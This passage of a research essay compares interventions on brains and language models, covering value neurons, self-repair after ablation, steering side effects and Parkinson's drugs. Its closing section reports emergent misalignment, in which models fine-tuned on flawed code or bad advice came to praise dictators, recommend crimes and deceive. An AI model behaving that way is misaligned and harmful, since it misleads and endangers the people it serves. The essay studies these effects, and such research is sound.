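In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) propose a closer match between networks and brains. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's activations. They call the neurons with these activations "value neurons", after brain cells that represent how valuable something is.

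AUC measures how good the predictions are. It is the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher rating than one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model started its answer, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests. Question length alone gave 0.62, so the neurons may partly represent how hard a question looks. At the end of an answer, scores were mostly above 0.8.

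Ablation had a larger effect. The researchers set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a Qwen model to zero, then tested the model on five sets of questions.

| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

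Ablating value neurons in another layer reduced the MATH500 score to 1.2%. Removing random neurons had little effect.

This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but it is weak evidence that they represent value. A model that lost only its estimate of whether it will succeed should judge its chances less accurately but still be able to do mathematics. Long calculations also have more steps that any kind of damage could disrupt than short factual questions do. Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may just have unusually large activations.

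To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers looked for activations that follow the temporal difference error. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the share of correct endings as the chance of success at that point, and the change in that chance from one paragraph to the next as the error. If 3 in 10 endings are correct before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the error is about +0.5. One neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

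That example is much clearer than the average result. Across all layers of one model, the average correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured errors was 0.28, even after the researchers left out paragraphs with small changes. Using the probe to choose the best of the model's four versions of each paragraph still raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

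Xu and colleagues say that their names describe similar computational roles and do not imply a biological match. "Value" is reasonable if it means an estimate of the chance of success, although nobody has shown that the model tries to raise that estimate. "Dopamine" is harder to justify. Dopamine in a brain helps change connections so that the animal acts differently next time, but no weights in a frozen model change in response to these neurons. The name fits the Llama features somewhat better, since they appeared in tasks where a model was learning from rewards in its prompt.

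Training on rewards does not seem to have created the value neurons either. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and selected the top 1% of neurons in each. Of all the neurons selected in at least one model, 28% were selected in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Many of the same neurons were therefore already informative before the model was rewarded for correct answers.

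### Which system is easier to change?

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* counts a system as more interpretable if people can change its internal states and predict the effect on its behavior. Some people think brains are more interpretable than networks by this standard. By the 1960s, experimenters with crude electrodes and very little access to the brain had found places in it that animals and people would work to have stimulated.

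Stable anatomy has helped researchers study drives in brains. The substantia nigra, a dopamine region, is in nearly the same place in every person and has counterparts in distantly related animals. Drives also cannot easily move to another part of the brain. A person with electrodes in the right places probably could not learn to shift the activity behind their fear elsewhere while staying just as afraid. Where a drive depends on its own type of cell, as hunger partly does, researchers can use a genetic marker to find the same cells in every animal.

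A network's goals have no fixed location of this kind. The maze network uses at least 11 channels and some unknown routes to pursue cheese. Retraining can also change where a network stores what it has learned, as it did when Lo and colleagues' models relearned place names in earlier layers. There is no particular reason to expect two networks trained from different random weights to use the same neurons for the same goal.

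But researchers often do not need to locate a goal to change it. The cheese vector and the emotion vectors each change many neurons, so a goal spread over many neurons can still be easy to steer. Removing it completely is harder, because missing one of the routes that produce it may be enough to preserve it. Locations can also be fairly stable among related models. Xu and colleagues compared two models trained from the same base model with different reinforcement learning methods, and their top value neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance.

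The early success with electrodes is also less impressive than it sounds, because changing motivation is easier than changing it in exactly the intended way. Even a well-placed intervention can be hard to check. Chen and Macosko note that many cell types in the innate part are rare. In a population of a few thousand neurons, a 30% loss might be only a few hundred cells, which is too few for standard counting methods to detect reliably.

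Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of goals. Stable brain regions and cell types are most helpful for changing innate drives such as hunger. They would not help a surgeon remove someone's goal of getting out of debt, which depends on learned concepts and probably has no dedicated cells. A network's goals are all learned, so it is fairer to compare them with learned human goals, and they are much easier to change than those.

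### What "the same drive" could mean

If someone says that a network and an animal have the same drive, they may only mean that both represent the same concept. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that language models represent hunger too, since people write about it. A researcher could probably extract a hunger vector from Claude and use it to make the model write about food, even though the model doesn't need to eat.

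Comparing effects on behavior is more useful. If desperate people are more willing to cheat, and the "desperate" vector makes Claude cheat more, then researchers can use what they know about people to guess which way an edit will push the model. They still have to test the guess, as the odd effect of strong anger shows.

Drives in animals and networks may have similar effects but change differently over time. Hunger grows while an animal goes without food, fades after a meal and helps the animal learn where to look next time. Nobody has shown that the cheese channels, emotion vectors or value neurons do this on their own in a frozen network. An animal kept from eating may eat more later, but that is no reason to expect a network to pursue a blocked goal harder once the block is gone, unless its context contains a record of what it missed, such as a list of unfinished tasks.

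## Compensation without learning

Finches that lose part of their song circuit recover over days, and a network can relearn a deleted concept during retraining. Some compensation is much faster. A system doesn't have to relearn anything if its existing connections can offset an intervention, so this kind of compensation could happen even in a network with frozen weights.

### Silencing one hemisphere or both

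The clearest example from brains involves mice planning a movement. *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits 1.7 seconds, and then licks left or right for water, depending on where the pole was. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a region near the front of the brain, already fire differently depending on which way the mouse will lick. Both hemispheres carry this plan.

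In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to briefly silence premotor cortex on one side. Its planning activity quickly came back, but not when they silenced both sides. They concluded that the intact hemisphere corrects the disturbed one. They also cut the corpus callosum, the fibers connecting the hemispheres, and found that each side could keep up its planning activity alone. As Hu and colleagues explain, the plan could have depended on one hemisphere, on two partly separate copies, or on each hemisphere needing the other. Comparing the effects of silencing one side and both sides pointed to separate copies.

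Relearning is an unlikely explanation, because the activity returned within a single wait, before the mouse had licked and found out whether it was right. The other hemisphere already had the information and the connections to send it across.

The recovery was incomplete and did not happen in every mouse. Chen and colleagues measured how differently neurons fired before left and right licks. At the end of the wait, the average difference was 2.87 spikes per second normally and 2.24 after they had silenced one side. Correct choices fell from 83.9% to 77.3%. In some sessions, silencing the left side also wiped out the plan on the right, and then neither side recovered. Having two copies of the plan therefore allows recovery only if one copy survives while the other is gone.

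Training seems to affect whether compensation occurs. In the mice with this one-sided dependence, the pole had always touched the right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the dependence tended to be in the opposite direction. So fast compensation may rely on what the animal learned before the intervention, even though it needs no learning afterward.

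Compensation also depends on which part is silenced. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* contrasts the mild effect of silencing one side of this region with the collapse in cortical activity caused by silencing the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

Information moves less freely in a language model than in a mouse brain. While the model computes one word, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Later layers may offset the loss of an earlier part, but they cannot send the missing information back to it.

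### Self-repair in language models

Later layers do offset losses in earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that it could complete with a fact, such as the sport a person plays. The researchers ablated one layer of attention heads at a time, replacing its output with the layer's output on other prompts, and recorded what the later layers did.

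When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 raised the score of the word the model had favored much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late layers normally lower the favored word's score, and these lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

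The model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensated for missing parts even though nothing in its training had explicitly prepared it to. It was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout had been one explanation for this kind of compensation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break a part by accident, which would make backups useful, but they call this conjecture.

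In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct word's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

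They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the loss of the head, so the model did better without it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism.

Some of it comes from normalization. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the last normalization layer divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Let S be the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, L the correct word's original logit, and d the head's direct contribution. If nothing else in the network reacts, then

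change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)L − (S/S′)d

With L = 15, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small groups of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier layers wrote and erase less when there is less to erase.

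### Removing the backups too

The closest match to silencing both hemispheres is an experiment on GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The model completed sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found three attention heads that help write the correct name and eight backup heads. The correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating the three main heads reduces this lead by only 0.28, or 11%. Ablating all eleven heads together reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

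Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that does nothing in the intact network can look exactly like a useless part, even given its activations, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. The difference appears only when the main heads are removed.

They therefore ablate every other head twice, with and without the main heads in place, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 remaining heads, compared with 10,296 to try every pair of heads in the network. The ranking places a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

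The backups respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The main limitation is that a researcher has to know the main heads before looking for their backups, and finding the main heads may be the hardest part when the target is a goal.

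### A fixed opposing influence

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of what looks like a network reacting to damage, as words like "repair" and "backup" suggest, is an influence that was already there before the damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the answer.

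Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers changed it in steps. They call the setting the dose and write it as λ. At λ = 1 the main neurons have their normal activations. At λ = −1 they have their activations from the statement's twin, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a given later neuron contributed to the correct answer. They found that this contribution, E, roughly follows a straight line:

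E = own + γλ

The first term, own, is what the neuron contributes when the main signal favors neither answer. The slope γ measures how strongly and in which direction the main signal acts through the neuron. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5.

| Main signal | λ | Neuron's contribution E |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | −2 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reversed | −1 | +1 |

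In the intact network, this neuron lowers the correct answer's lead by 2. When the main signal becomes neutral, the neuron lowers the lead by only 0.5, so a researcher who compares the two cases will find that it has "repaired" 1.5. When the signal is reversed, the neuron even supports the correct answer. The neuron opposes the main signal, so its effect changes when the signal does, even though own and γ stay the same.

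Ahmad and colleagues call neurons with a negative slope "counterweights" and those with a positive slope "relays". Relays weaken along with the main signal and so add to the damage. Of 81 later neurons and other small components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so other components may divide differently.

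A backup that switches on only after damage should instead give a curve that stays flat until the signal gets weak enough, then rises. To check, the researchers fitted each line using three doses, then measured the response at two new ones, λ = ½ and λ = −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear, because slightly curved lines predicted the same measurements better. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law fails.

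The weights provide separate evidence that the opposition exists before any ablation. In all four models, components whose input weights aligned with the main neurons' output tended to have steeper slopes. Researchers can calculate this alignment without running the model.

Even a backup that seems to do nothing can fit the law. If own = 1 and γ = −1, its contribution is 0 in the intact network, where the two influences cancel, and 1 when the main signal is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the same kind of name task that Gong and colleagues used. Seven fit the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism.

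The law also shows that setting an activation to zero may not be a neutral way to remove a signal. Suppose a main neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 1 for its false twin. The neutral value is 3, and zero lies beyond the value for the false statement, at λ = −1.5. Setting the activation to zero therefore signals "false" more strongly than the false statement itself does. Replacing the activation with an average is safer, though not exactly neutral for every pair of statements.

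### How much each source contributes

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the two teams intervened differently. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually shrinks the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not shrink the stream and can enlarge it. They say their result does not apply to deletions, so both figures may be right.

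In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured several sources of self-repair at once on the name task. When they set ten heads of GPT-2 XL to zero, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the correct name supplied 0.32 logits of this by suppressing it less. Changes in other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The 0.51 is a net figure and could include the effects of other components that oppose the correct name, so we cannot tell from it how much of the repair was new support for the answer. A fixed opposing influence probably explains a large part of self-repair, but it has not yet been shown to explain all of it.

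Repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared models from one family after removing 0.5 logits from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up about 0.55 and ended slightly better than it started. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38.

A likely reason is that the small model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtract an amount equal to about 25% of its final lead, compared with 5% in the large model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favor the answer too strongly in their middle layers and that later heads correct this. Self-repair would then be a by-product of correcting ordinary errors rather than a defense against damage. They have not shown that the overshoot causes the suppression, though the two broadly rise and fall together during training.

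Larger models still compensate somewhat. In another test on the 12-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues removed 0.85 logits, but the output lost only 0.58. When they stopped selected backup heads from responding, the output lost 0.88.

Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, but the other experiments on self-repair used narrow tasks, such as recalling a fact, choosing a name or judging a statement. All of them measured the effect on one word of output at a time. A goal affects many decisions, and a part of the network that compensates in one situation may not do so in another.

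### Resistance to steering

Over a longer answer, a model can also react to what it has already written. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved 3.8% of its answers while steering continued, and none when it was not steered.

The result depends on how strong the steering is. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength for each topic so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. When they used the same strength for every topic, the rate of successful restarts peaked at 1%, at a strength just below the usual one. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the model repeat itself. The source of the steering vectors mattered less. Vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a successful restart rate of 3.6%.

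To find the 26 features whose ablation reduced restarts by a quarter, the researchers compared the model's activations on its own answers when each followed the right question and when it followed a wrong one. Ablating these features did not make first attempts worse, and ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce the restart rate. On 20 new prompts, ablating the 26 features lowered successful restarts by 30 to 45%.

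The features therefore contribute to the restarts but do not look like a single error detector. About half were more active in off-topic text and about half less. Most restarts also persisted after the ablation. Other features may serve the same function, or the network may have compensated for the missing ones, in which case the reduction in restarts understates the ablated features' role.

At least three terms could describe the model's behavior: regulation, error correction and imitation of human text. Regulation fits worst, because Llama usually continues without restarting.

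Error correction fits better, since the off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. Without steering, about 95% of these restarts improve the answer, compared with about half under steering, so steering seems to interfere with the correction.

The behavior could come from imitation. People write "wait, that's not right" and then usually do better, and language models learn from a lot of this text. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on invented answers that start off-topic, admit the mistake and correct it. The more of these examples it was trained on, the more often it restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. A model can pick up the habit of restarting without getting better at correcting itself. The researchers tried only one training recipe, though, and did not steer the model during training.

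Imitation and error correction are compatible explanations, because a habit copied from people can still correct errors. Together they account for most of the evidence, but they do not fully explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself while the steering continues.

The recovery resembles the mouse experiment in that the user's question remains in the context as an undisturbed record of the task, much as the intact hemisphere holds a copy of the plan. Steering that also changed how the model understood the question would be more like silencing both hemispheres.

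### Small effects and later recovery

As in the mice, removing a single part of a network can understate that part's role, because other parts can make up for the loss through connections that already exist. Ablations in GPT-2 Small show this directly. An attention head may therefore be important to a goal-directed behavior even if ablating it alone barely changes that behavior. Researchers can test for this by also ablating the head together with others whose effects grow when it is missing. This check matters most in small models, if the results on the name task hold more generally.

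Compensation in a frozen network does not grow with time as it can in a brain. A finch's song improves over days because its brain keeps changing. In a frozen network, later layers respond to an ablation during the same computation, and the same input gets the same response on every run. If an edit to a goal still works after this immediate compensation, self-repair will not gradually weaken it.

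The model's own text is the exception, because it becomes new input for later computations. Researchers looking for delayed recovery in a frozen model should therefore test it on long tasks where its earlier output is included in the input, rather than only repeating the same short prompt later.

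## Side effects from shared parts

An intervention that still works after the brain or network compensates for it may have side effects, which are changes in behavior other than the intended one. Side effects have at least three causes, and only one of them requires living tissue.

### Spread, sharing and knock-on effects

Some side effects occur because an intervention physically spreads past its target. Current from an electrode also excites neighboring cells, and an injected drug can seep into the next region. Otchy and colleagues had to check for this when they silenced part of the finches' song circuit.

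An intervention on a brain can spread from its target to neighboring tissue because both sit in the same fluid and conduct the same current. The numbers in a network don't have neighbors in this physical sense, so changing one activation leaves the others in its layer unchanged. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but only because the researcher chose a method that acts on all of them.

If one part does two jobs, even a perfectly placed intervention will affect both. Non-living systems also have shared parts. In the computer chip that Jonas and Kording studied, all three games they tested needed many of the same transistors.

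Knock-on effects occur when the goal changes exactly as intended and other behavior changes as a result. Someone who loses interest in alcohol may stop going to the bar and see less of their friends. An AI agent that cares more about speed may run fewer tests on its code. These effects don't require biological tissue either, and they don't mean the intervention was faulty.

In principle, experiments can distinguish the three causes. If confining the intervention more tightly removes the side effect but keeps the intended change, the cause was the intervention spreading beyond its target. If every method that changes the goal produces the side effect, it is probably a knock-on effect. If a precise intervention on one part produces the side effect but a different way of changing the same goal does not, the likely cause is that the part is shared.

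### Dopamine drugs and gambling

The movement problems of Parkinson's disease come mainly from the death of dopamine-producing cells in the substantia nigra, which leaves the striatum short of dopamine (Staubo, Fuskevåg and colleagues, 2023, *Dopamine agonist serum concentrations and impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*). Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Both help people move, but some people who take agonists develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior.

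According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the evidence for years came mostly from case reports and small samples. Researchers in the DOMINION study, which a drug manufacturer funded, then interviewed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 13.6% of them had at least one of the four disorders. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% among the others.

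Later studies found the same pattern. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) report rates of 15.4% with agonists and 6.9% without among 470 patients in Luxembourg. Staubo and colleagues found much higher rates over five years, with 51.5% of patients who had ever taken an agonist developing a disorder, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. DOMINION counted only people who had a disorder when they came to the clinic, while the five-year study counted everyone who developed one during follow-up. The screening method also matters. In a Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, researchers using a questionnaire found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients.

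None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so patients on agonists may already have differed from the others. The five-year study, *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018), strengthens the case that the drugs were the cause. It found that the disorders became more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. The symptoms do not depend on having Parkinson's disease, since *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi et al., 2020) found more of them in patients who took agonists for hormone disorders.

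A drug for movement can affect gambling because the brain uses dopamine for both movement and motivation. One dopamine pathway, from the substantia nigra to the striatum, helps control movement. Another, the mesolimbic pathway, is important for motivation and reward. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links impulse control disorders to stimulation of dopamine receptors there.

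Suppose the disease has reduced dopamine signaling to 40% of normal in the movement pathway but only to 80% in the motivation pathway, and a drug adds 50 percentage points to each. The dose raises movement signaling to 90%, which is nearly normal, but it also raises motivation signaling to 130%, which is too high.

The drug's spread through the brain contributes to this side effect, because a drug that stayed in the movement pathway might not make anyone gamble. But the spread causes this problem only because the movement and motivation pathways both respond to dopamine. If motivation depended on a different chemical, the same pill could reach the whole brain without this effect.

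The total amount of dopamine signaling doesn't fully explain the risk. Corvol and colleagues found no strong association with levodopa. *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* reports a comparatively high risk for pramipexole and ropinirole, two agonists that act on the D3 dopamine receptor. Staubo and colleagues compared 19 patients who had a disorder with 27 who showed no sign of one. Six hours after a dose, ropinirole users with a disorder averaged 6.3 nanomoles of the drug per liter of blood, compared with 4.2 for those without. Pramipexole users showed no clear difference, though the groups were very small.

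Of the 19 patients who scored above the threshold for a disorder, seven said it was not a problem at all, so a doctor who only asks whether the drug is causing problems could easily miss the disorder.

### Overlapping directions in networks

Networks also share parts, partly because they seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. If each concept has its own direction in the activations, a layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. It can fit many more if they only have to be nearly at right angles. Researchers call this idea superposition.

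The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a residual stream with 5,120 entries, two random directions have a typical overlap of about

1/√5,120 ≈ 0.014

so the network can store a lot of extra concepts at little cost. But real concepts are not spread out at random. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that they often form clusters, so steering toward a cluster disturbs many of them at once. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons are mostly easy to interpret, there should be less accidental overlap, but related concepts could still overlap.

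A case with two dimensions shows what overlap does. Let the activations be h = (2, 1). A researcher steers along v = (1, 0), and another concept has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is

v·w = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

The reading on w starts at h·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with strength 2 changes the activations to (4, 1), and the reading on w becomes 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. It has risen by 1.2, which is the steering strength times the cosine. In general,

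(h + αv)·w − h·w = α(v·w) = α cos θ

At right angles the reading on w would not change, and at more than a right angle it would fall.

The formula also gives researchers a way to test whether overlap fully explains side effects. If it does, steering along w should move the reading on v as much as steering along v moves the reading on w, since v·w equals w·v.

### Cross-effects among 67 behaviors

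Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this on three small language models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They listed 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, empathy and taking the initiative, and made a steering vector for each. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were made for. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths to prompts ranging from coding problems to angry customer messages. Another model rated every answer for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each of the three models gave about 128,000 answers.

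The result is a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. A typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random steering directions changed ratings by about 0.007. Among the largest effects, steering one model toward clear explanations of policies raised its rating for initiative by 1.09 points.

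Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. Many effects were also asymmetric. Among the pairs where steering toward either behavior reliably affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smallest model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity can predict this difference, because the similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering.

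Sharing may still be important, because the cosine only describes the layer where the researcher steers, and later layers transform the activations before they affect behavior. Suppose steering toward behavior A adds (1, 0), steering toward B adds (0, 1), and the next few layers turn these into (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). If A depends on the first number and B on the second, steering toward A raises B by 0.5, while steering toward B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine predicts neither effect because the original directions are at right angles.

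The matrix also includes side effects that follow from the intended change. Steering one model toward minimal answers lowered its rating for giving examples by 0.92 points, as expected, since a short answer has little room for examples. A single pattern, in which the model elaborates more or less, explains about 64% of the variation in the matrix. But roughly half of the reliable side effects barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, and answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects. Those that remain are more likely to come from shared parts, though the study cannot show this for any particular pair.

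### Limiting the damage

Sharing would be less of a problem if researchers could steer in ways that mostly avoided it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the intended concept, and averaged eleven measures of side effects, such as losses in fluency, mathematical ability and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

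Some methods that steer activations could make the model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt could, but all of those methods also caused more side effects on average. One of the most effective methods raised the concept's score by 1.30 points in the larger model, with an average loss of 0.12 across the eleven measures, each rescaled to a common range. Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. The comparison with prompting depends on giving all eleven measures equal weight.

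Weak steering sometimes improved behaviors it was not aimed at. Steering in the opposite direction removed these gains or turned them into losses. If steering only damaged the network, both directions should have made it worse. This is good evidence that the intended concept and the other behaviors overlap.

A vector's side effects can also depend on the situation. Yang and colleagues tested steering on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the common method of subtracting average activations, the smaller model's expression of the concept increased by about 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But on a two-point scale, the relevance of its answers fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, so testing only in English would have underestimated the side effects by more than half.

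Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce side effects by changing the path that steering takes. Their method, COAST, fixes how strongly the final activations should point toward the target, then looks for the activations that reach this value with the least disturbance to other concepts. If x is the new set of activations, they measure the disturbance as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ summarizes which directions the network uses most when it processes ordinary text. Moving along a heavily used direction therefore costs more.

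In the two-dimensional case, adding (2, 0) raised the reading on w from 2 to 3.2. Adding (2, −1.5) instead gives (4, −0.5). The reading on v still rises from 2 to 4, but the reading on w is now 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, exactly where it started. However, anything that depends on the second number has moved by −1.5. The trick works well only if the network rarely uses that direction, and a crowded network has few such directions. (COAST also keeps the length of the activations fixed, which this example ignores.)

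Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by using it to steer whether four models refused requests. At the same rate of success, it kept accuracy on unrelated tests up to 20 percentage points higher than adding a vector did. But most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the length fixed. In one Llama model, a simpler method that also keeps the length fixed had average success of 52.7% and accuracy of 60.1%, while COAST had 54.8% and 60.4%. In a Qwen model, COAST did slightly worse than the simpler method on both.

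They also found that their measure of disturbance correlated strongly with lost accuracy on all six tests. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they compared different strengths of steering, and stronger steering both increases the disturbance and makes the model less accurate. Many other measures would probably have shown a similar correlation.

### Emergent misalignment

Changes to the weights can have much broader side effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising dictators and recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20% for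 eight selected questions and 6% for a set of 48.

In a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the harmful behavior disappeared. So learning to write this code is not enough to cause the side effect, which also seems to depend on what the examples imply about the author's intentions.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in bad behavior. Models with nearly the same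 overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a single score leaves out much of the side effect.

One explanation is that the network uses a single representation of what kind of character is speaking for every topic. To look for it, Nadaf gave a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this for four unrelated fields. The directions that separated reckless from cautious speakers overlapped about 657 times as much between fields as random directions would have.

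Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model without this fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. One would expect this if the intended change and the side effect depend on the same part of the network. In another experiment, however, Nadaf did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' control result. Models trained on the flawed code misbehaved in 1.8 to 5.2% of answers, and those trained on the educational version in 4.5 to 8.0%. These results also come from only one model.

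Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful data and ranked their attention heads by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five locations appeared in every model. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment and found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier reports that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment largely failed to hold up once they controlled for answer length. Domingues and colleagues say researchers still dispute the cause, and some attribute it to the training process rather than a shared character.

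A change in the model's character could also cause misbehavior. If fine-tuning gives a model the general goal of causing harm, bad answers on other topics follow from that goal. But the researchers trained it only on code or medical advice. This narrow training could produce a general goal only if the network already used something in common for the narrow task and the general goal, so sharing is still part of the explanation.

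### Measuring and forecasting side effects

Interventions on brains and networks can both have side effects because different behaviors depend on shared parts. A drug can change both movement and gambling because both depend on dopamine. Steering a network can change several behaviors because they depend on overlapping directions and on later layers that mix those directions. A researcher who edits a goal should therefore expect side effects even when the edit reaches exactly the intended part of the network.

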